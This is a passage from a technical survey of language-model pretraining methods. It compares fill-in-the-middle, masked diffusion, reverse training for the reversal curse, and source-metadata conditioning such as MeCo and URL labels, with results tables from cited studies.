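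The two models fill a gap by writing from opposite ends. With the prefix "The quick" and the suffix "dog", the forward model might write "brown fox jumps over" while the backward model writes "lazy", then "the", then "over". Once they produce a matching passage (at least four tokens in the experiments), the program joins the two halves and checks whether the forward model would have produced the rest itself. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, this method was 3% to 6% faster than FIM.

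Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with FIM models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of code. At 2.7 billion parameters, their model solved 30.7% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.5% for FIM. The difference was larger in a separate natural-language experiment, where their model had a perplexity of 9.54 on a collection of web pages, compared with 11.92 for FIM.

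For the main infilling results, they also changed the attention layers so that each direction could use what the other had already generated. This improves infilling, but the forward model is no longer a drop-in replacement for an ordinary language model. The table shows the share of gaps filled correctly on the first attempt.

| Parameters | FIM | Meet in the Middle, standard attention | Meet in the Middle, changed attention | Changed attention without the agreement term |
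|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 11.8% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| 1.3 billion | 15.7% | 15.6% | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| 2.7 billion | 22.8% | 24.7% | 26.3% | 23.2% |

With standard attention, the method had a modest advantage at two sizes and none at the third. Modifying the attention added 1.6 to 2.1 points. Without the agreement term, the model with modified attention was no better than FIM at the smallest size, worse at the middle size and only slightly better at the largest. The method therefore needed the new objective, and the modified attention improved its results further.

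This is evidence that rearranging the training data does not always produce the best infilling model. It doesn't settle which method uses computation more efficiently, because the network has to process each text in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues reported similar training times, but that was because the two directions ran in parallel. They had no matched model trained only from left to right, so their claim that the method improves ordinary ability rests on the comparison with FIM.

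### How code models use infilling now

FIM became the usual choice for models that write code. Gong and colleagues list CodeLlama, CodeGemma, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and Codestral among the models trained with it. Most known FIM rates are 50% or less, while Bavarian and colleagues recommended 50% to 90%. DeepSeek-Coder's developers, for example, stayed at 50% after finding that performance dropped significantly at a higher rate.

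*Seed-Coder* (2025) reports using only the suffix-first format, at a rate of 50% in the main stage of pretraining and 10% in a later stage. This format did slightly better in its developers' tests too. They suggested that attention favours the two ends of a sequence, where the suffix-first format puts the text on either side of the gap. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes Mify-Coder, reports little difference between two rates, one of them 30%. Its developers chose 25%.

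The sentinel format is harder to use with chat assistants because their software wraps each message in special tokens that separate the user's text from the model's reply. *From Completion to Editing* (2026) notes that this structure conflicts with the sentinels. Developers often describe the gap in ordinary language instead, but training a model to follow instructions tends to weaken its infilling, according to *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025). As a remedy, that paper proposes adding an instruction to the FIM format so that a programmer can also specify what the missing code should do.

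The model can also write an edit. In the search-and-replace format, it repeats the code to be changed, then gives the new version. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, compared this with a format that embeds FIM tokens in a chat message. Search-and-replace worked better with the same amount of training, probably because it resembles the pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) that made up part of the training data.

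The Qwen Team added both kinds of examples in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. This stage covered trillions of tokens in total, so the model had far more opportunity to learn a new format than in Bavarian and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs, which used 50 billion tokens.

Developers now also use infilling to train coding agents, which carry out longer programming tasks on their own. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) describes training examples in which a comment marks where a function body is missing and the prompt is an ordinary request to complete it. The target is an explanation and an implementation written by Google's Gemini. The original code is used only to filter out unsuitable answers, so the model no longer trains on the passage removed from the document.

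## Diffusion language models against reordered training data

Fill-in-the-middle training reorders the text but keeps the causal mask. Masked diffusion language models drop the causal mask, train on corrupted text and use a different loss, so they change the network, the text and the objective together. A single model can then in principle predict any part of a text from any other part. This makes them the strongest recent case for changing more than the data, and several teams have tested how much of their advantage an ordinary model can gain from reordered or corrupted text.

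### Training and generation

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Training works as follows:

1. For each text, the program draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a mask token with probability t, independently of the others.
3. A Transformer without a causal mask predicts all the hidden tokens at once from the visible tokens on both sides.
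4. The program adds up the losses for the hidden tokens and divides the sum by t.

With x̃ for the masked text, the loss is

L = E [ (1/t) Σᵢ − log p(xᵢ | x̃) ], summed over the hidden positions i

Dividing by the masking rate t compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 100 tokens and a rate of 0.5 hides about 500. Dividing by t multiplies the first sum by 10 and the second by 2, so both versions get the weight of about 1,000 predictions.

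BERT masks a fixed 15% of the text, while LLaDA masks a varying share, up to all of it. LLaDA's loss is also an upper bound on the text's negative log-probability, which makes LLaDA a proper generative model.

| | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | The original text | The text with a random share of tokens hidden |
| Tokens in the loss | All | The hidden ones, half of the text on average |
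| Context for each prediction | Earlier tokens | Visible tokens on both sides |
| Generation | One token per step, left to right | Several tokens per step, in no fixed order |

LLaDA generates a response by starting with a sequence of mask tokens and filling it in over several steps. The developer chooses the length and the number of steps. At each step, LLaDA predicts all the masked tokens, then masks some of them again, usually the least probable ones. With 100 tokens and four equal steps, it keeps 25 tokens after the first step, 50 after the second and 75 after the third. LLaDA learns in fine-tuning to fill unused space with end-of-text tokens, so its responses can be shorter than the chosen length.

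Generating text in fewer steps saves time but can reduce quality. The model predicts the tokens within a step independently, so it can produce mismatched pairs such as "New Angeles". Each step takes more computation than in an autoregressive model, because without a causal mask the model cannot reuse stored keys and values.

### Diffusion as training on every order

*Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (Xue, Xie and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result that links diffusion directly to reordered data: the diffusion loss equals an autoregressive model's loss averaged over all possible token orders.

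An autoregressive model with a random order uses a random set of known tokens to predict one other token, chosen at random, at each step. A diffusion model also starts from a random set of visible tokens, but it predicts all the hidden ones. Its loss is multiplied by 1/t, where t is the probability of masking each token. Averaged over t, this factor gives each text with l hidden tokens the weight 1/l, which turns the sum of l losses into their mean. The expected loss is therefore the same for both models. XLNet's permutation objective has the same form but covers only about a sixth of the positions.

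Diffusion therefore combines two changes that researchers can test separately. It trains the model to predict text in many orders, which reordered training text can also do. It also lets the model attend to context on both sides, which requires removing the causal mask.

Learning every order is harder than learning one. Xue and colleagues trained identical decoders and found that random orders slowed early learning considerably. Even a single fixed random order was much slower to learn than left to right. By the chain rule, the lowest possible loss is the same for every order, so the difference reflects how hard the predictions are to learn. Using left-to-right order for 10% of the examples made the any-order model much better at left-to-right prediction and also better at random orders.

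An earlier study led by Nie estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss on fresh data. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reexamined this estimate with about 1,700 models. The next table shows how many times the autoregressive model's compute diffusion needed.

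| Diffusion design | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Whole text, scored with the upper bound | 17.8 |
| Whole text, scored exactly | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0 |

The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 comes only from a change in measurement. The upper bound averages over random orders, but in practice the model first fills the position where it is most confident. Wang and colleagues scored each text in that order, which gives an exact probability.

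The later savings in compute come from new designs. A block model generates blocks from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. The separate encoder processes the finished text, so only the smaller decoder processes the masked block. Smaller blocks need less compute largely because they restore the left-to-right order, and a block of one token would make the model autoregressive. Smaller blocks also remove some of diffusion's flexibility, since the model can use later tokens only if they are in the same block.

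### Many passes over little data

Diffusion does better when data is scarce and developers can afford to train on it many times. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The results for 100 million were:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one pass | 7.07 | 10.65 |
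| Best loss | 3.71 | 3.55 |
| Passes at the best loss | 50 | 500 |

The best losses correspond to perplexities of about 41 for the autoregressive models and 35 for the diffusion models. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the real difference may be larger. The autoregressive models began to overfit, while the diffusion models were still improving at the end. However, the best diffusion model used about 29 times as much computation as the best autoregressive one. According to the fitted formula, doubling the unique tokens multiplies the computation diffusion needs to catch up by about 4.5.

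Prabhudesai and colleagues then tested whether the variety of orders explains the advantage. They trained autoregressive models with 278 million parameters for 100 passes, using one to 16 token orders. The causal mask stayed in place, and each token kept its original position number. More orders lowered the loss on normal left-to-right text and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss approached that of diffusion.

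The program created each new order by adding random noise to the tokens' position numbers and sorting the tokens by the result. The standard deviation of the noise was 1 for the first new order and 15 for the last, so most tokens moved only a short distance in a text of about 2,000 tokens. This fairly mild reordering recovered most of the benefit without two-sided attention or a new loss. It is the most direct evidence for the data-based approach in the dispute over diffusion.

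### Why the tests of masking disagree

Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried to improve autoregressive models by hiding parts of the input or dropping attention weights at random, but neither method lowered the validation loss. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about masking. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged the models' scores on six language tests.

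| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.83 |
| Autoregressive, masked inputs | 47.98 |
| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

Masking the inputs while still predicting the next token made the autoregressive model perform almost as well as the diffusion model. Two standard regularisers did better than either: weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and one applied to the feed-forward layers, the parts of a Transformer that process each token separately.

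A third study, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported that masking and dropout both helped an autoregressive model, but neither made it as good as a diffusion model.

| | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 140 million | 0.6 billion | 1 billion |
| Unique tokens | At most 100 million | 3 billion | 1 billion |
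| Passes | 50 | 120 | 96 |
| Masking | Blocks attention to some tokens | Removes inputs at a rate that varies by text | Removes inputs at a fixed rate, from 10% to 90% |
| Result for the autoregressive model | No improvement | Close to diffusion | Improvement, but below diffusion |

Differences in masking may explain much of the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues set the attention weights of the selected tokens to zero in every layer. Each Transformer layer adds its output to a token's existing vector, so a token's own content remains at its position even when nothing attends to it. The model could therefore still use the current word to predict the next one. Gao and colleagues removed the input itself, so the model often had to predict the next word without the current one.

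The masking rate also affects the results. Gao and colleagues drew a new rate between 0 and 1 for each text, so the model also trained on nearly complete texts. They found that stronger masking worked better in the long run, although it raised the loss early in training. A test with only 50 passes could miss part of this benefit. Ni and colleagues used fixed rates and found that 10% worked best. Performance collapsed at high rates, probably because the model then never trained on intact text.

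The experiments also differed in how scarce the data was. Gao and colleagues used five unique tokens per parameter, Ni and colleagues used one, and Prabhudesai and colleagues used fewer than one. Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models overtake autoregressive models later when there is more unique data and earlier when the model is larger. Gao and colleagues' experiment was therefore the least favourable to diffusion. They also applied the additional dropout and weight decay only to the autoregressive model.

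The measures also differ, since Prabhudesai and colleagues judged masking by validation loss, while the table from Gao and colleagues gives test scores. Ni and colleagues showed that an autoregressive model can keep improving on multiple-choice tests after its validation loss starts to rise. The model becomes overconfident, which raises the loss, but the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers keeps growing.

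These studies show that diffusion models learn more from scarce data than autoregressive models trained with a standard recipe, but that recipe is a weak baseline. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, which Gao and colleagues found too low to prevent overfitting. The baseline's weak regularisation therefore explains part of diffusion's apparent advantage. Dropout and weight decay change neither the data nor the architecture, so their success does not favour either approach.

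Diffusion still performed better in the largest of these experiments. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of code, mostly Python. On the MBPP programming tasks, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training, but on HumanEval it did so only near the end. They estimated that diffusion needs more than 100 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to reach its full potential.

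### The reversal curse

Diffusion language models and reordered training data are also competing remedies for the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to answer questions that require "B is A". For example, a model trained on "Paris is the capital of France" may learn to continue a sentence about Paris, yet fail to name the capital of France.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse to next-token prediction. If *a* always comes before *b* in the training text, training raises p(*b* | *a*) but does nothing to ensure that p(*a* | *b*) is also high. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test must use the correct inverse relation, since "Ann is Ben's teacher" implies "Ben is Ann's student", not "Ben is Ann's teacher".

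Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, treated the problem with data. They trained on every text in both its normal and its reversed order, with the usual loss and causal mask. Like DistAug's reversed text, this makes the model predict earlier parts from later ones. They found that what the program reverses is crucial:

| Method | "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York" becomes |
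|---|---|
| Word by word | York New, Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Names kept intact | Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Random segments | Syracuse, New York (reverse) born in (reverse) Cruise was |

The bracketed word stands for a special token between segments. The other two methods need no marker because the word order already shows the direction.

In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on invented facts that linked names to descriptions. Each fact appeared in one order, and the questions required the opposite order.

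| Fine-tuning data | Name from description | Description from name |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversal, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversal in segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helped the model recall names but not descriptions, which are longer and could still be split up. In tests with artificial five-word names, accuracy was 2% with word-by-word reversal, 22.7% with segments of up to two words and 100% with segments of up to five.

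Pretraining in both directions lowered average test scores only slightly when computation was held equal. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions, using random segments, and it averaged 48.8% on nine standard tests. A normal model averaged 47.5% when trained on the same data and 49.4% when trained with the same amount of computation, which allowed twice as much fresh text.

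Pretraining brought much smaller gains on real facts than fine-tuning did on invented ones. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked to name the celebrity, the normal model with equal computation was right 0.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model was right 3.6% of the time. Its reversed data was mostly reversed word by word, with names kept intact in 5% of it. In another experiment, models could recover people's names from full biographies but not from a birth date alone.

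LLaDA received no special training for reversal. Nie and colleagues tested it and two autoregressive models on 496 pairs of lines from well-known Chinese poems, giving each model one line and asking for the next or the previous one.

| Model | Previous line | Next line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 |

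LLaDA recalled previous lines almost as well as next lines, which supports the idea that training on every order reduces the reversal curse. However, it beat Qwen by only 4.4 points on previous lines and trailed it by 27.1 points on next lines, so its two scores are close partly because its forward recall is weak. The models also had different training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of diffusion.

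No experiment applied both methods to the same facts, so the percentages for reverse training and LLaDA are not comparable. They do show that a causal mask does not prevent a model from answering reversed questions if the training text includes the reverse order. Removing the mask is not always enough, since Golovneva and colleagues cite earlier work in which encoders like BERT, which have no causal mask, still showed the reversal curse.

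### Random orders with a causal mask

Some models combine random orders with a causal mask. In *σ-GPTs*, Pannatier, Courdier and Fleuret (2024) shuffled the tokens of each training text into a new random order and trained a GPT-style model to predict the next token in that order.

Like XLNet, σ-GPT needs the position of the token it will predict next. This requires one change to the network, a second positional encoding, so that each input includes that position as well as the current token and its own position. Prabhudesai and colleagues did without a second encoding, probably because they used only 16 fixed orders, which a model can infer from the positions of the first few tokens.

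A user can fill gaps with σ-GPT by supplying the known tokens first and then the positions of the missing ones. Ordinary text modelling suffered, however. Pannatier and colleagues measured perplexity on left-to-right text:

| Training order | OpenWebText | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 18.14 | 20.30 |
| Random | 30.43 | 39.85 |
| Half left to right at first, then gradually all random | 18.64 | 16.69 |

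Neither longer training nor a larger model closed the gap, but the gradual schedule nearly closed it on OpenWebText and reversed it on WikiText-103. The comparison uses the lowest values reached during training, so the gradual schedule's values may come from a stage when the model still received some normal text.

Xue and colleagues' any-order model, AO-GPT, extends σ-GPT by supplying the target position to every layer. It also shows a disadvantage of the causal mask, which makes a prediction depend on the order in which the known tokens arrive, even when the tokens and their positions are the same. *OrderGPT* (Yang, Lyu and Hu, 2026) reproduces the perplexities on WikiText-103 for random prediction orders. AO-GPT scored 45.4, and SEDD, a diffusion model of similar size with two-sided attention, scored 40.6. Averaging AO-GPT's predictions over 64 arrangements of the context reduced its perplexity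 to 41.5, close to SEDD's.

Two-sided attention was therefore better at modelling text in any order, but the mask made generation faster because it let AO-GPT store keys and values. Xue and colleagues measured a 25-fold speedup over SEDD. AO-GPT's text was worse than SEDD's at normal sampling settings, but similar in quality when both models favoured probable tokens more strongly.

OrderGPT starts from AO-GPT but learns a single order for all texts. The positions receive random labels, so the model has no indication of which one comes first. It begins by training on random orders, and the program records Aᵢⱼ, the average attention that predictions for position i give to position j. It then computes the strength of each mutual connection and looks for coordinates z that place strongly connected positions close together:

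Wᵢⱼ = √(Aᵢⱼ Aⱼᵢ)

minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

The coordinates must have a mean of zero and a fixed overall length, since otherwise they could all be equal. Sorting them gives an order, which is reversed if necessary so that later positions attend more to earlier ones. A small added network learns to predict this order from the attention values. Training gradually switches from random orders to the learned one, which then stays fixed.

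For English text, the learned order was almost exactly left to right. Its Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two orders, was 0.997, so about 99.85% of position pairs were in the normal sequence. Perplexity on WikiText-103 was 39.2, compared with 55.6 for an any-order model trained for the same number of steps and 51.8 for a model that switched to an arbitrary fixed order. In a smaller test, an ordinary left-to-right model was still slightly better.

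The additional network thus learned the order that normal text already has. Learning an order is useful for data without a natural sequence, such as tables, where OrderGPT also outperformed the any-order model. For text, the result suggests that random orders are worthwhile only if a model needs the flexibility or has to reuse scarce data.

### Larger models and infilling

Loss alone may not show which kind of model is better. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Uniform-state diffusion models, which corrupt text with random tokens instead of masks, had higher (worse) perplexity than autoregressive and masked diffusion models but outperformed both on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

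LLaDA also did well on mathematics for its size. It solved 70.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 53.1% for Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two were nearly equal on MMLU, a broad knowledge test (65.9% for LLaDA and 65.4% for Llama 3), but LLaDA did worse on MBPP (38.2% compared with 47.4%). Nie and colleagues suspected that differences in training data explain both the strengths and the weaknesses.

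A model that can attend to both sides of a gap should be better at infilling. On HumanEval-FIM, which tests filling in a missing part of a program, LLaDA scored 73.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 73.3%, each with two worked examples in the prompt. On ordinary HumanEval problems, they scored 33.5% and 34.2% respectively. LLaDA therefore showed little sign of an advantage specific to infilling code, although Llama 3's much larger training set may have offset one.

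## Source labels in large-scale pretraining

CTRL's developers put web addresses in front of documents so that users could steer the model. Six years later, other researchers used this format to try to make a model learn more from the same amount of text. Web collections mix encyclopedias, jokes, forums and company reports. A model trained without labels has to work out from the words alone what kind of text it is processing, whereas a label provides this information at the start.

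These researchers also had to handle text without a source label, a problem that CTRL left open. All of CTRL's training text carried a code, but most users of a general model don't supply a source.

### Labelling the source, then removing the label

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, called their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". Metadata is information about a document, such as its source or date. Training has two phases:

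1. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line with its domain name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss covers only the document, because training on the label itself slightly hurt results in preliminary experiments.
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on ordinary documents without labels. The learning rate continues on the same schedule.

MeCo doesn't change the network, and the web addresses it uses as labels come with the data. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the training needed to reach that score by a third.

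Gao and colleagues measured this saving at only one size. At the other sizes, MeCo raised the average by 0.2 points (600 million parameters) and 0.6 points (3 billion and 8 billion). They ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different text, and the average varied by about 0.1 points. This estimate excludes any variation from the first nine tenths.

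MeCo's benefit appeared only in the tests. It did not make the model better at predicting unlabelled text, where its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model.

The next table shows why the cooldown is necessary. All four models have 1.6 billion parameters, and none received a label during testing.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7% |
| Labels throughout | 50.3% |
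| 90% labelled and 10% unlabelled, mixed together | 56.4% |
| Labelled for the first 90%, unlabelled for the last 10% | 56.7% |

Constant labelling lowered performance by 5.4 points when the label was missing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the score fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Bavarian and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem, in which loss on normal text rose when they put every document in fill-in-the-middle format.

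The 2022 argument for the data route therefore needs a qualification, because a marker can make a model worse at handling text without it. The remedy is also a change to the data. Developers don't have to redesign anything, but they do have to plan a cooldown on unlabelled text at the end of training. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, while 30% reduced the average to 56.2%.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

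The labels still affected the model after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for a set of science questions, and put it before the prompt. This raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model gained only 0.1 points. They chose the addresses without testing alternatives, so they could not have selected the ones that happened to score well.

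The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a common-sense test, MeCo scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model and used a classifier to rate their toxicity. Starting with "en.wikipedia.org" reduced toxicity in both models, but more in MeCo. With the address, MeCo's toxicity was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it. These samples had no other prompt, so the result doesn't show that an address would still reduce toxicity if a prompt inviting toxic text followed it. CTRL's "Wikipedia" code lost most of its advantage once a prompt followed it.

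### What a model may not learn when it is told the source

Nobody knows exactly which properties of a source shaped the text of a real web page. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using artificial languages. A program starts each text from one symbol and expands it in five rounds, replacing every symbol with two or three others. In each round it uses one of two sets of rules, and each combination of choices is a source, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sources.

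The labels named the rule sets for one, three or all five rounds. Half of the training texts had labels, and the other half had uninformative mask tokens in the same place. In the test, the models had to complete an unlabelled text from its opening. The table shows how often the whole text was grammatical.

| Rounds labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
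| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels greatly reduced performance with five-token prompts. With longer prompts, partial labels helped by a few points, but full labels did not clearly help at any length. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the rule sets from the models' internal vectors. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels. After 50 to 100 tokens, they did almost as well on these models as on the one trained without labels.

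To explain this, Higuchi and colleagues split the prediction of a continuation y from a prompt x into two parts, where j is the source:

p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x)

The model has to learn how each source continues the prompt, p(y | x, j), and how likely each source is given the prompt, p(j | x). Labelled text trains only the first, because the label already specifies the source.

Suppose half of a collection comes from a business site and half from a recipe site. "Apple" is the first word of 9% of the business pages and 1% of the recipes, so a page that begins with "Apple" has a 90% chance of being a business page. The next word is "has" on 80% of these business pages and 10% of these recipes. The correct probability of "has" is then

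0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.73

A model that knows both sites but can't infer the source might treat them as equally likely:

0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.45

Counting all other words as one outcome, the average loss for this word is:

| Training text | Source inferred correctly | Sources treated as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Labelled | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Learning to infer the source lowers the loss by 0.16 on unlabelled text but does not lower it on labelled text, so training on labelled text does not reward learning it. The resulting weakness at inferring sources matters less after a long prompt, which contains enough clues to identify the right source even with crude inference.

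This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It implies that the models trained with labels should have a higher loss on unlabelled text just after a short opening. Higuchi and colleagues checked the loss at several positions and found almost no difference. After five tokens it was 0.887 for every model, including those that hardly ever completed a text correctly from that point. As with DistAug, models with nearly identical losses produced very different output.

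Although half of the training data in this study was unlabelled, this did not preserve the models' ability to infer a source from a few tokens. The study did not include a cooldown like MeCo's, so it is unknown whether one would restore that ability.

### Missing labels in real text

Experiments with web pages fit the finding about prompt length. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They put the full web address before 90% of the documents and an empty label before the rest, mixing the two throughout training. A model trained this way can work without an address at any point in training, whereas a MeCo model needs its cooldown first.

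When each test prompt included five worked examples, the average score was 46.7% with ordinary training and 47.8% with addresses. The model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. With no worked examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo and could not reproduce its benefit. MeCo scored 46.7% with worked examples, the same as ordinary training, and 46.2% without them. Fan and colleagues suggested that differences in the data, models and testing software might explain the result. MeCo's saving of a third therefore does not always hold, even for models of about the same size.

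A direct measurement of what a missing label costs comes from Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*. They trained pairs of models on news articles, one with each article's web address, country and continent in front and one without. For one pair with a billion parameters, the perplexity on the words of new articles was:

| Training | Tested with labels | Tested without labels |
|---|---|---|
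| With labels | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without labels | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Compared with the model trained without labels, the model trained with them had about 6% lower perplexity when tested with labels and about 5% higher perplexity when tested without them. The uncertainty ranges for the two tests without labels overlap, so the 5% figure is only approximate.

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly wanted models to give the right answer for each country. They wrote 1,700 questions that don't name a country, such as which agency publishes the census, and asked each one for two countries with different answers. They measured how often changing the country shifted the model's preference towards the correct answer for both countries. Both 3-billion-parameter models received the country in the prompt. The one trained with labels succeeded in 24.1% of cases and the one trained without them in 21.4%, so most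 of the effect came from naming the country in the prompt, which needs no special training.

### Which labels help, and where to put them

Labels seem to help by grouping related documents. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7%. Very broad groups worked less well, with an average of 56.2% when labels contained only the ending of the domain, such as "org". Random strings would be of little use for steering, though, because nobody could invent a meaningful new one.

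In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) studied the labels' level of detail more systematically, again training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They put labels either before or after the text. The scores are averages over nine tests, on which ordinary training reached 46.7%.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
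| Educational quality, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Educational quality, two-digit score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Five tokens without any meaning | 47.1% | Not tested |

Labels placed before the text helped only when they were detailed. This may explain why the model-written topics in the MeCo experiments worked almost as well as domain names. Writing those topics took about 1,500 GPU hours, as much as pretraining the model, while web addresses require no extra computation. Combining the web address with the detailed quality score brought no lasting gain.

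The differences are small, and Fan and colleagues repeated only the runs that beat ordinary training. Adding the same five tokens to every document also gave part of the improvement, although these tokens contain no information about the source. The model had learned to attend to them differently depending on the quality of the text. Some of the benefit of labelling may therefore come from giving the network extra positions to use in its computation.

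When a label comes after the text, the causal mask prevents the model from using it to predict the text, so the label cannot serve as a condition. The model instead learns to predict the label from the document, which trains p(j | x), the inference that labels in front of the text leave untrained. The best labels placed after the text saved about 20% of training. This placement also avoids any dependence on a label at the start of a prompt. It might reduce the failures on short prompts, but the grammar study did not test it.

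The best labels for learning are not necessarily the best for steering. In the earlier study by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, broad labels for topic and format did not speed up training, but they gave users effective control over the output. Simply adding the label had little effect, so the program amplified it. For each possible next token, let s be the model's score before the softmax:

s = s(without label) + γ · [s(with label) − s(without label)]

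A γ of 1 gives the normal labelled prediction, and a larger γ exaggerates the label's influence. GPT-4o rated continuations of 50 health-related openings from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.0 without a label, 8.3 with a health label and 9.1 with the label amplified to γ = 1.5. The same amplification did not help a model trained without labels. Too much amplification can make the output false. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". The method needs two predictions for every token.

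### Metadata in Step 3.5 Flash

Developers have also used source labels to train much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of which are active for each token, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example begins with a readable string that gives its type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, subject domain and source.

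At first, the loss covered both the string M and the text x:

L = − log p(M) − log p(x | M)

After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers dropped the first term, so the string still appeared in front of the text but the model no longer had to predict it. MeCo's cooldown instead removes the label, which prepares the model for unlabelled text.

The developers assumed that by then the model had learned to use the metadata, so further training could focus on the text. Because the metadata comes before the text, learning to predict it mostly teaches the model how common each kind of document is, not how to recognise a document's source. Gao and colleagues excluded the label from the loss from the start. The StepFun Team's account of the metadata includes no comparison showing whether including it in the loss for the first 3.8 trillion tokens helped.

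## Labels for good and bad text in training

A web address gives only a hint of whether a text is rude, false or badly written. Developers can instead label each passage as good or bad and train the model on both kinds. They then put the good label at the start of generation to steer the model towards the kind of text they want.

### Conditional training

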